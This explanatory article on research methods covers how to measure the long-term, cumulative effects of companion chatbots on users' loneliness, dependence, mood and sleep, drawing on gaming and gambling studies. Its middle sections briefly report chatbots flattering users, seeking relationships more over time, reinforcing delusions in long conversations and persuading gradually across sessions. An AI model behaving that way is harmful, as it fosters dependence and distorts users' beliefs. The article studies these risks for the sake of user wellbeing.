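# Measuring the cumulative long-term effects of chatbot companionship on users

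## What is a cumulative effect of chatbot companionship, and why do short tests miss it?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are made for this purpose. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT also count as companion chatbots when people use them this way, as many do.

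Researchers have begun to study whether months or years of chatbot companionship make people more or less lonely, make them dependent on the chatbot, or take time away from friends or sleep. Most chatbot safety tests last one conversation, so they cannot measure these effects. Psychologists who study gambling and video games have worked on slow effects for longer. They measure the same people repeatedly, and much of their method also applies to chatbots.

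### How many people use chatbots for company

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults matched to the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants, and only 5% used AI designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI in general were more likely to use AI this way. Everyone surveyed had signed up for an experiment involving a month of chatbot conversations, so the sample probably overrepresents people comfortable with the technology, and 33% may be somewhat high for the UK.

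Newer American figures range from 4% to 27%, and much of that gap comes from how pollsters worded the question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. One in ten said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 4% said they use them for "companionship" (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, 20% use them for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of people 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

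The 27% comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from May. It counts adult internet users who had turned to a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of this group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, and 20% had used one when lonely. A fifth of 27% is about 5%, close to Pew's 4%. A broad question gives a higher figure among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

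For a study of slow effects, the shares of weekly and daily users matter more than the share of yearly users. Based on figures from Kirk and colleagues, a random sample of 1,000 UK adults would include about 80 weekly users and 40 daily ones, which is few for comparing different types of user. But some people already have long histories of use. In the Elon survey, 17% of companion users said the relationship began at least three years earlier.

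### Four ways an effect can build up

A cumulative effect is a change in a user that depends on the history of use and not only on the latest conversation. Suppose two otherwise similar people have the same conversation with a chatbot tonight, but one of them has talked to it every night since spring. If an outcome such as a loneliness score depends only on the latest conversation, both people will have the same score tomorrow. If the earlier conversations also affect the score, the effect is cumulative.

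A delayed effect need not be cumulative. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training chatbots for users' long-term well-being, uses the term "long-horizon outcomes" for effects that can appear days, weeks or longer after an interaction ends. If bad advice from a single conversation led someone to lose their job a month later, that would be a long-horizon outcome but not a cumulative one.

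Cumulative effects can develop in different ways. The invented scores below are for four users on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means lonelier. All four start at 40 and drop to 37 straight after their first conversation. The later scores are taken in the morning, before any conversation, so that they exclude the temporary relief that follows one.

| Shape of the effect | Before use | Just after first conversation | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 | Week 24 |
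|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady accumulation | 40 | 37 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 52 |
| Threshold | 40 | 37 | 40 | 40 | 47 | 52 |
| Short benefit that fades | 40 | 37 | 35 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Displacement | 40 | 37 | 40 | 41 | 44 | 52 |
| *Displacement: weekly hours with friends* | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Under steady accumulation, each week of use adds half a point. Nobody would notice half a point, and no questionnaire could reliably pick it up in one person, yet after 24 weeks it has grown to twelve. With a threshold, use does nothing measurable until it passes some amount, here between weeks 8 and 12, and then the score jumps. The user with the fading benefit really is less lonely for a couple of months and then returns to the starting point. Something like this fading happened in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, where participants at first rated a chatbot that sought a relationship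 11 points more engaging than one that avoided it, and only 4 points more by the twentieth session. (That is a rating of the chatbot, of course, and no measure of loneliness.)

Displacement works differently because the harm comes from the time the conversations take up, not from the conversations themselves. The user spends fewer hours with friends, and loneliness rises as those friendships weaken. Displacement describes a mechanism more than the shape of a curve. Its loneliness scores could be mistaken for a mild threshold effect, and only the extra row on hours with friends distinguishes the two.

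A test that stops after one conversation would correctly find a three-point drop for all four users, but it would not show where each was heading. At week 4, the threshold and displacement scores are both back at 40, which looks like no effect, and the user whose benefit is about to fade looks like a success. A single measurement at week 24 would find three scores of 52 but would not show how each user got there. The path matters in practice because a cap on weekly use might prevent the threshold harm altogether but would only slow the steady harm, while the user in the displacement case mainly needs the evenings with friends back.

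Effects with any of these shapes can also be beneficial. A shy user might gain a little confidence each week from practising conversation, and a short test would miss that too.

### What one conversation leaves out

In a typical safety test, someone gives a chatbot a prompt or a scripted conversation and grades the reply. The test doesn't measure what happens to a user over the following months. Anderson and colleagues argue that chatbots can therefore look well behaved while many small nudges, each harmless by itself, add up to entrenched beliefs or over-reliance.

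Developers also train chatbots on short-term feedback. Human raters compare two replies and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred kind without waiting to learn whether the advice turned out well. Even if the developer did wait, and a user was worse off in June, it would be hard to tell which of several hundred replies since January contributed. Computer scientists call this a credit-assignment problem. Users' own impressions are similarly biased towards how they feel at the moment. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI. All four users in the table would have said the same after their first conversation.

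Making the test conversation longer does not solve this. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions signs of mental health trouble ten times. Ten mentions in one session may reflect curiosity or an exploratory talk about the subject, while one mention a week for ten weeks may point to a lasting and more dangerous pattern. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a chatbot or evaluator that measures time by the number of messages would treat them alike.

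The example is a thought experiment, and one could argue the opposite, that ten mentions of despair in a single night might well be an acute crisis and the more urgent of the two cases. But that reading also depends on knowing when the messages were sent. A test without dates has only the count, which is not enough to judge how much danger the person is in.

Mitchell and colleagues sort the risks that need time to show into four kinds:

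- **Socio-affective** risks concern feelings and relationships. Attachment can deepen as the chatbot remembers more about the user, and emotional reliance on it can get in the way of human company.
- **Cognitive** risks concern skill and judgement. People who hand over reasoning or remembering may lose the ability through lack of practice, and habit can raise their trust in the chatbot beyond what its answers deserve.
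- **Epistemic** risks concern beliefs and values. They include delusions that a flattering chatbot keeps confirming, political views that shift by tiny steps, persuasion spread thinly across many sessions, and slow change in a person's goals.
- **Clinical** risks are the onset or worsening of conditions such as anxiety and depression, and compulsive use that escalates.

The evidence is stronger for some of these entries than for others. Mitchell and colleagues note that earlier research on persuasion has concentrated on manipulation visible within one session, so gradual persuasion across many sessions is mostly a hypothesis for now. The entries also overlap, since someone who compulsively seeks out a chatbot for comfort fits under two of them.

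In the loneliness table, the history of conversations changed the user, but in the entry on delusions, a long exchange can also change how the chatbot behaves. Mitchell and colleagues point to findings that models respond worse to delusional statements as a conversation grows, although they handle the same statements safely in brief exchanges. A short test would then misjudge the chatbot's behaviour, even if the user hadn't changed.

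### Terms for following people over time

The basic tool for studying slow effects is the cohort study, in which researchers measure the same people repeatedly. Each round of measurement is called a wave, and the path of a person's scores across the waves is called a trajectory. The last six columns of the invented table would make a cohort study of four people with six waves, one taken minutes after a conversation.

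Gallup surveyed young people in a single wave and found that those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. According to Gault, the researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link. A single wave leaves all three possibilities open. If the supposed outcome (loneliness) drives the supposed cause (chatbot use), statisticians call this reverse causation. If a third factor drives both, they call it confounding. For example, moving to a new city could leave a person lonelier and with more free evenings to spend with a chatbot.

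Surveying the same users in several waves lets researchers compare each user with themselves over time, which a single wave cannot do. Suppose one user averages 2 hours a week with a chatbot and scores 30 for loneliness, while another averages 10 hours and scores 60. Between these two people, more use goes with more loneliness. But if the heavier user scores 57 in weeks with 12 hours of use and 63 in weeks with 8, then within that person more use goes with less loneliness. A one-off survey would pick up only the between-person difference. Stable traits such as shyness cannot confound the within-person comparison, because a person is about as shy in one week as in the next. Things that change from week to week still can, such as a break-up that raises both loneliness and chatbot use.

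An average can also hide the effect on the users of most concern. Suppose a year of use raises loneliness by 6 points in people who were lonely at the start and has no effect on everyone else. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is 3 points, which is not the effect in either group. Loneliness at the start is then a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size or direction of an effect.

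Attrition, the loss of participants between waves, biases results little if people leave at random but a lot if the harmed leave first. Suppose that, of 100 users, 80 stay the same and 20 become lonelier by 10 points, so the true average rise is 2 points. If 15 of those 20 stop answering, the average rise among the remaining 85 is only 0.6 points. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants finished, which is a high rate for so many scheduled sessions. Studies that run for years give participants many more chances to drop out.

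### Why gambling and gaming are useful comparisons

People take up chatbot companionship, like gambling and gaming, freely and enjoy it at first. Many come to no harm, but for some the habit grows until it damages the rest of their lives. Kirk and colleagues draw the parallel using a distinction from psychology between "liking" an activity and "wanting" it, which normally go together. In severe but rare cases, for which they give gambling as one example, people keep wanting what they no longer much like. In milder and more common cases, such as heavy smartphone use, the activity takes time from sleep, exercise or being with others.

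Gambling is a poor comparison when it comes to money. Researchers can measure a gambler's losses and compare them with income, and those losses are bad for the gambler under almost any view of harm. Talking to a chatbot has no direct equivalent. A subscription costs money, but the fee does not rise because a user had a bad night. The nearest equivalent is time, which is ambiguous because an hour with a chatbot may replace an hour with a friend or an hour of doing nothing. Gaming is a closer comparison, since what players give up is also usually time.

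Researchers can apply only some of what they know about gambling and gaming to chatbots, which answer each user personally. Mitchell and colleagues argue that chatbots are riskier than earlier technologies because they adapt to the individual, remember what the individual has told them, and lead people to treat them as human. Two people who spend equal hours on the same chatbot may have very different experiences, so hours alone measure exposure less well than they would for a slot machine.

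Developers also change chatbots while people are using them, and an update can alter the manner of something that a user regards as a friend. Anderson and colleagues mention users who complained when an assistant flattered them too much and complained again when it turned cold. Chatbots have also changed over the longer term. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. A two-year cohort study may therefore follow its participants through several rather different chatbots with the same name. If scores jump in month 14, the cause could be fourteen months of use or a new version released in month 13. To separate the two, researchers need at least the dates of every update and every survey wave.

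## What counts as harm, and how does it differ from heavy use?

Hours of use alone do not show whether a companion chatbot is harming someone, so researchers have to measure harm separately. One person may spend three hours a day writing role-play stories with it and still see friends every weekend. Another may spend as long but have tried several times to stop and no longer return friends' calls. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise says that similar amounts of use can mean casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance or a central way of managing emotions.

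Researchers can measure outcomes in a person's life, such as loneliness, contact with other people, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. They can also measure the person's relationship with the chatbot, including emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot to cope with feelings. Problematic use means use that a person struggles to control and that damages other parts of life.

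### Questionnaires for loneliness, contact and mood

Psychologists developed questionnaires for most of these outcomes long before chatbots became common, and Mitchell and colleagues urge AI researchers to adopt them. The table paraphrases a typical question from each of six of these questionnaires.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Typical question | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale (version 3) | How often do you feel you lack companionship? | 20 questions, 1 to 4 points each; 20 to 80 in total, higher is lonelier |
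| Social contact | Lubben Social Network Scale (short form) | How many friends do you see or hear from at least once a month? | 6 questions, from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more); a total below 12 out of 30 suggests isolation |
| Depression | PHQ-9 | How often have you had little interest or pleasure in doing things? | 9 questions, 0 to 3 points each; 10 or more out of 27 suggests at least moderate depression |
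| Anxiety | GAD-7 | How often have you been unable to stop worrying? | 7 questions, 0 to 3 points each; 10 or more out of 21 suggests at least moderate anxiety |
| Wellbeing | WHO-5 | How much of the time have you felt cheerful? | 5 questions, 0 to 5 points each; the total times four gives 0 to 100, higher is better |
| Problematic gaming | Internet Gaming Disorder Scale | Have you had serious conflicts with family or friends because of gaming? | 9 yes-or-no questions; five or more "yes" answers meet the proposed threshold |

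Loneliness and social contact need separate scales because a chatbot could improve one and worsen the other. A user who talks to it every evening may feel less lonely but also see fewer friends. A study that used only the UCLA Loneliness Scale would detect the benefit but miss the loss of contact.

These scales were also not designed for chatbot users, who may count the chatbot as a companion when answering the question about companionship and as a friend on the Lubben scale. Researchers can specify that they mean human friends, but changing the wording makes comparisons with older studies less exact.

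The PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WHO-5 all cover the past two weeks, so a researcher who gives them every week gets consecutive answers that partly describe the same days.

No questionnaire for emotional dependence on a chatbot has a comparable record. A recent one, the AI Attachment Scale by Kasturiratna and Hartanto, has 15 questions and was tested on 1,259 people. According to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, the scale separates emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and feeling that AI deserves respect or moral consideration. Only the questions about replacing human contact come close to describing a harm. Because a meaningful bond can also support someone's life, the editorial proposes that concern should begin when a person repeatedly has trouble adapting the bond and this has consequences.

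### One question or twenty?

A long scale takes more of the participant's time but is more precise, because a careless or odd answer to one question matters less when it is averaged with nineteen others. Statisticians express this precision as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not random error. If all questions are equally good and each has reliability *r*, a scale of *k* questions has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

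*A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* (Krossbakken, Pallesen and colleagues, 2018) used an eight-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which had a reliability of about 0.80 in the later waves. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single question of the same quality would have a reliability of 0.33, meaning that two-thirds of the variation between people's scores would be noise. Three questions would have a reliability of 0.60, and twenty would have 0.91.

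Random errors may be acceptable in a survey of 10,000 people, where they largely cancel out in the average, but they are a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know which of 40 daily users are getting worse. A full twenty-question scale would reduce these errors, but few people will answer it every evening for a year, and those who are struggling may be the first to give up. A reasonable compromise is to ask one to three questions often and give the full scale every few months.

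Adding participants cannot fix a question that is too narrow or embarrassing. Some people won't admit to being "lonely" when asked directly, which is one reason the UCLA scale avoids the word. A single question about companionship would miss someone who has company but nobody to confide in.

### How gaming researchers separated keen players from troubled ones

In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, proposed nine criteria for "internet gaming disorder". Critics objected that many keen but healthy players would meet several of them, so some researchers divide such criteria into peripheral and core. The peripheral criteria are preoccupation with games, tolerance (needing to play more to get the same satisfaction) and playing to change one's mood. Someone in the first months of a romance could easily meet the equivalent of all three. The core criteria are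 conflict with other people, problems caused by gaming, withdrawal (feeling bad when unable to play) and relapse after trying to cut back, which is a sign of lost control.

In *Normative, passionate, or problematic?*, Peeters, Koning and colleagues (2019) asked Dutch adolescents about the nine DSM-5 criteria in two surveys a year apart. The first survey had 1,928 participants with an average age of 13, and 1,420 took part in the second. The researchers used latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers without a preset threshold. In the first wave, the boys fell into three classes: recreational players (67%), engaged players (30%) and problematic players (3%, or 26 boys). The girls fell into only two, recreational (90%) and engaged (10%). The analysis may have missed girls with serious problems, because even at the boys' rate a problematic class would have contained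 only about 15 girls, which is very few for this method to detect.

These are the shares of boys in each class who answered "yes" in the first wave:

| Criterion | Recreational | Engaged | Problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in relationships | under 1% | 19% | 92% |
| Lying about gaming | under 1% | 19% | 85% |
| Giving up other activities | 3% | 28% | 89% |
| Loss of control | 4% | 39% | 96% |
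| Withdrawal | 2% | 55% | 100% |
| Preoccupation | 7% | 55% | 92% |
| Escapism | 16% | 48% | 89% |

Preoccupation was common among both engaged and problematic boys, while relationship problems and lying were much less common among engaged boys than problematic ones. Withdrawal separated the two classes only slightly better than preoccupation did, although it counts as a core criterion. Even the best single question was far from enough to tell the two classes apart. These percentages imply that about 87 boys reported relationship problems, but only 24 of them belonged to the problematic class, because there were far more engaged boys.

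The DSM-5 threshold of five criteria had a similar weakness. It would have labelled 55 boys as disordered in the first wave, and 29 of them were in the engaged class.

This is somewhat circular, because the method built the classes from the same answers that then distinguish them. Questions that weren't used to form the classes provide better evidence. Boys in the problematic class were more impulsive than engaged boys in the same wave and had more trouble making and keeping close friends. Time spent playing was less informative. The two classes did not differ significantly in days per week or hours per day in the first wave, though the problematic boys played for longer in the second. Life satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three classes, so a wellbeing scale alone would probably have missed the boys with problems.

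A year later, only 3 of the 26 boys classed as problematic players were still in that class. Another 13 had become engaged or recreational players, and 10 had left the study. Depending on what happened to those 10, the share who remained problematic could be from 12% to 50%.

Krossbakken and colleagues used fixed rules to classify Norwegian adolescents, who were 17 at the start and answered three yearly surveys. "Addicted" gamers met all four core criteria and "problem" gamers met two or three. "Engaged" gamers met all three peripheral criteria and at most one core criterion. Everyone else, including people who did not play, formed a comparison group. The researchers then estimated how likely people were to move between groups:

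| Starting group | Stayed engaged or became so | Stayed a problem gamer or became one | Stayed addicted or became so | Joined the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 52% | 20% | 2% | 26% |
| Problem | 16% | 59% | 8% | 17% |
| Addicted | 0% | 53% | 35% | 12% |

Most addicted gamers improved, but usually only as far as the problem group. Engaged gamers almost never became addicted, which supports the view that engagement is not an early stage of addiction. However, a fifth of them became problem gamers. Gamers addicted at the start were much more likely to miss both later surveys, so the 35% figure is uncertain.

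In this sample, engaged gamers had more symptoms of depression after two years than the comparison group, even after the researchers adjusted for depression at the start. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations for engaged gamers and 0.58 for addicted gamers. Anxiety increased relative to the comparison group only among addicted gamers.

The number of groups also depends on the method. Myrseth and Notelaers (2018) found five groups when they applied latent class analysis to what appears to be the same Norwegian survey in *A Latent Class Approach for Classifying the Problem and Disordered Gamers*. But researchers keep finding heavy players who are doing well. *Maladaptive Personality Functioning and Psychopathological Symptoms in Problematic Video Game Players* describes "passionate" gamers who played for more than four hours a day and had few psychological problems.

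### Does the language of addiction fit chatbots?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, counted at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and trouble functioning in daily life, and that research on chatbots has not supplied it. They worry that the label could turn an ordinary habit into an illness and lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

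There is reason to be cautious about the questionnaires. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, most of which had surveyed people only once. Five set out to validate a new scale, while many others adapted questions about social media, smartphones or computers. One study took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

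Validation showed that a scale's questions were consistent with each other, but the questions did not always measure what the scale's name suggested. Five other studies in the review reused a "Dependence on AI" scale that includes fear of becoming obsolete and the need to keep up an updated image. A student worried about finding a job could score highly on it without feeling attached to any chatbot. Another scale combined seeing ChatGPT as "an intimate friend" and preferring it for finding information with difficulty stopping, the only one of the three that suggests a loss of control.

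This mismatch is especially bad for research on companionship. Six studies in the review set out to examine psychological or emotional dependence, but only one used questions that mainly measured it. Four used questions about addictive or compulsive behaviour, and the sixth used a mixture. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also warns that questions about craving and withdrawal may confuse emotional dependence with needing the chatbot to get things done.

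Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), who find the concept of addiction useful, accept in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that treating normal behaviour as an illness is a risk, but reasonably reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed is a risk too. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), they studied 334 Reddit posts and compared them with six components of addiction: preoccupation, mood change, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. They distinguish addiction to escapist role-play, to a chatbot treated as a companion, and to endlessly seeking information. A Drexel University study of 318 posts found all six components in teenagers' accounts of chatbot use, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*.

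These posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and see their lives suffering. They cannot show how common this is, because people who are content with their chatbot have little reason to write about quitting. The posts also cannot show that the chatbot was the original cause of the trouble.

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, give a different argument for the addiction framework. They propose that compulsive use could interact with an existing vulnerability to psychosis, so clinicians should watch for both. This hypothesis is based on early clinical observations and concerns rare cases.

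Some of the six components fit companion chatbots badly. People use companion chatbots to feel better, so almost any satisfied user could report a change in mood. Escapism, the gaming criterion closest to mood change, was the one that boys who gamed recreationally reported most often in the Dutch study.

Withdrawal is also ambiguous. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal while noting that this is not a clinical diagnosis. But psychologists who study attachment treat distress at separation as a normal sign of a close bond, along with seeking comfort from the other person and feeling more confident because of them. *Human-AI attachment* discusses researchers who apply this stricter definition to chatbots. Under that definition, distress that counts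 towards addiction on one questionnaire would count towards attachment on another.

Conflict and failed attempts to cut back are better signs of problematic use than frequent thoughts about the chatbot, because neither follows simply from enjoying a chatbot or caring about it. Questions about them should also name the consequence. A contented heavy user is much less likely to answer "yes" to "Have you missed work or cancelled plans because of the chatbot?" than to "Do you often think about it?"

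Calling the result an addiction needs stronger evidence. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder normally requires the problems to last at least 12 months, which a month-long chatbot trial could not show. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 22 empirical studies of engagement with and dependence on conversational AI, and rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in 6. For now, "problematic use" is the safer term. Even a high score on a chatbot dependence scale does not by itself indicate addiction or harm, as *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* notes about the scale it used.

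### Leaving room for benefits

An addiction questionnaire has no score for a user whose life has improved. Suppose that, over a year, 10 of 100 users get worse by 5 points, 30 improve by 5 points, and the rest stay the same. A scale that measures both improvement and decline would show an average improvement of 1 point, but one that counts improvement as zero would show an average harm of half a point.

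Benefits are plausible enough that studies should measure them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion chatbots relieved loneliness, although Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, consider the evidence for lasting relief still preliminary. In gaming, adolescents who play with few or no signs of a problem report better health than those who do not play, according to *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents*. This may be because healthier adolescents are more likely to play, but a study that asked only about symptoms could not have found the difference.

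The UCLA, Lubben and WHO-5 scales can measure both improvement and decline. The PHQ-9 can measure improvement only in people who start with some symptoms, because its lowest score is zero. Researchers could add questions about specific gains, such as whether a shy user has started more conversations with people. Mitchell and colleagues also point to newer scales that measure whether technology helps people grow or find meaning.

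### When a question changes its meaning

To compare scores over several years, researchers need a question to mean the same thing in every wave of a survey, which statisticians call measurement invariance. For example, a survey might ask people to rate the statement "I rely on my AI" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the first wave, most people who agree may mean that they need a chatbot for comfort. A few years later, when assistants book appointments and manage the household, people who agree may mean only that they rely on their AI as they do on a phone.

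A simple model shows what this would do to the scores. Suppose each answer equals a starting level plus a slope times the person's true emotional dependence. The starting level is the answer of someone with no dependence, and the slope is how strongly the answer reflects dependence. In this invented example, the starting level rises from 1 to 2 between the waves and the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.3:

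| True emotional dependence | Answer in first wave | Answer in later wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 (unchanged) | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Neither person has changed, but the less dependent one appears more dependent than before, and the more dependent one appears less so. A researcher might conclude that chatbots harm casual users and help attached users.

Researchers test for this by fitting a model in which slopes and starting levels may differ between waves, then checking whether forcing them to be equal makes the fit much worse. Equal slopes mean that each question reflects the underlying trait equally strongly in every wave. Comparing average scores also requires equal starting levels. Peeters and colleagues ran these tests on the nine gaming criteria and concluded that scores from their two waves were comparable. Only one of their two measures of fit favoured the model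 with equal starting levels, so the support was incomplete. Their waves were also only a year apart, and gaming is a well-established pastime.

If only one question drifts in meaning, the test can detect it, and researchers can let that question's slope and starting level vary while the stable questions link the waves. The test helps much less if every question drifts in the same way, because the drift then looks like real change. Questions about specific events should hold their meaning better. "In the past week, did you stay home to talk to a chatbot when you had planned to see someone?" will probably mean much the same in five years. Researchers can also interview some participants at each wave about what they had in mind when they answered.

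## How can exposure to a companion chatbot be measured?

To find out whether a chatbot made someone lonelier, researchers have to measure the person's exposure as well as the loneliness. Exposure means how much, how often, for how long and in what way the person has used the chatbot. Hours per week are the easiest part to record, but these two invented users have the same hours and little else in common:

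| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the chatbot | 7 hours a week | 7 hours a week |
| Frequency | An hour every day | Two long sessions a week |
| Time of day | Early evening | After midnight |
| Time since first use | Two months | Three years |
| Time with other people | 21 hours a week | 7 hours a week |
| Purpose | Entertainment | Comfort |
| Content | A detective story | Arguments with his family |
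| Chatbot's behaviour | Plays the suspects | Tells him that it missed him |

### What hours leave out

Recording the time of day matters most when the outcome is sleep. Földes (2026), in *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults*, analysed the play records of 1,578 adult gamers in the UK and US. Each extra 10 minutes a day of play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. was associated with an increase of about 0.9 percentage points in the chance of reporting poor sleep quality. Late-night play was not clearly linked to sleep duration, daytime sleepiness or wellbeing. A weekly total of playing time could not have shown this pattern. Földes also had to exclude 120 people whose time zone was unknown, because a timestamp alone does not show whether it was night where the player lived.

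Time since first use is harder to interpret because people who dislike a chatbot stop using it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it, and people who had used it less intensively at the start were more likely to have stopped. Comparing three-year users like Ben with two-month users like Ana can therefore mislead, because the newer group still includes people who will quit before they reach three years.

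Researchers can also express chatbot use as a share of waking time or of social time, which here includes time with both the chatbot and people. Suppose Ana and Ben each spend 7 of their 112 waking hours a week with a chatbot, or 6%. If Ana also spends 21 hours with people and Ben spends 7, the chatbot takes up 25% of her social time and 50% of his. The share of social time is more informative about displacement, but it can rise without any extra chatbot use. If Ana's friends moved away and her time with people fell to 7 hours, her share would also be 50%. A study of whether chatbots reduce contact with people should therefore record chatbot time and time with people separately, so that the measure of exposure doesn't include the outcome.

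The share of people who appear to use chatbots for companionship depends heavily on how the question is asked. For an earlier paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (unrelated to the Elon University survey of the same name), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults on Character.AI. When asked for their one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "companion" to describe their relationship with the chatbot. Because many people had several purposes, the follow-up survey asked them to rate each one separately. That is a better question, but its answers can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Both surveys also collected descriptions in people's own words, which are easier to compare. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described using them for companionship rose from 173 to 217.

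The amount and purpose of chatbot use can be related to wellbeing in opposite ways. In the 2025 survey, people who used chatbots more intensively tended to report higher wellbeing, while those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they were intensive users. Measuring only intensity would have missed the lower wellbeing among people seeking companionship. The survey measured intensity with a questionnaire about how people engaged with the chatbot, so it only roughly indicates hours of use.

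### When the chatbot changes and the user does not

Suppose Ben spends 30 hours with the chatbot in April and 30 hours in May, for the same reasons and at the same time of night. On 1 May the developer releases a version that expresses affection more often and asks him to stay longer. Ben's exposure increases even though his habits stay the same, because each conversation now contains a higher dose of relationship-seeking behaviour. The dose is the strength of the feature under study in each conversation. An update can also lower it, as when Replika removed erotic role-play.

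Kirk and colleagues controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship in their experiment, but researchers studying everyday use have to measure this. They can record when the chatbot was updated and each person's settings, such as memory and the chatbot's character. They can then score samples of its replies with one fixed set of rules, for example from 0 (never seeks a relationship) to 10 (constantly seeks one).

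The choice of sample matters because users also influence how a chatbot behaves. If Ben writes more affectionately in May, the replies may become warmer even if the developer hasn't updated the chatbot. Sending the same test messages to the versions before and after an update would isolate the effect of the developer's change, while scoring Ben's own conversations would show how warmly the chatbot replied to him. A study needs both scores to tell whether a warmer chatbot changed Ben or his own messages made its replies warmer.

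### How accurate are people's own estimates?

Most studies of digital media ask people how much they use it. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and automatically logged use from 44 studies. The correlation between the two was only 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Differences in logged use therefore accounted for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in reported use.

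Group averages were also unreliable. The average estimate fell within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount.

If the errors in people's self-reports are random, they make real effects look smaller. Suppose the true correlation between chatbot use and loneliness is 0.30. With self-reports as inaccurate as these, a survey would show a correlation of about 0.30 × 0.38 = 0.11. To have an 80% chance of detecting the link at the usual 5% significance level, the survey would need about 600 participants, instead of the 85 needed if use were measured accurately.

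Errors in reported use that depend on the outcome are worse, because they can create a link where none exists. If everyone used a chatbot for 5 hours a week, but lonely people reported 7 and everyone else accurately reported 5, a survey would wrongly find that lonely people used it more. Parry and colleagues cite one study in which the size of people's errors was related to their wellbeing, and several in which accuracy depended on how much people used the technology.

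Scores on questionnaires about problematic use had a correlation of only 0.25 with logged use, which would be expected if the questionnaires measure loss of control rather than time spent.

These comparisons mainly covered phones and social media, with no category for chatbots. People may remember an hour-long conversation better than fifty glances at a phone. Among the gamers Földes studied, reported and recorded play correlated at 0.49, which is higher but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

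### What logs miss

A log from one company covers only that company's product. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 312 of 408 people who donated their ChatGPT histories also used another AI service more than once a month. If someone moves from ChatGPT to Character.AI, their ChatGPT log shows less use even if their total use has doubled.

The duration of a conversation can also overstate exposure. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users exercised their legal right to a copy of their ChatGPT data and donated it. Conversations in one group lasted 16.6 hours on average, although the average conversation had only about six turns. People can reopen an old conversation days later, and the time between the first and last message then includes the time they spent away.

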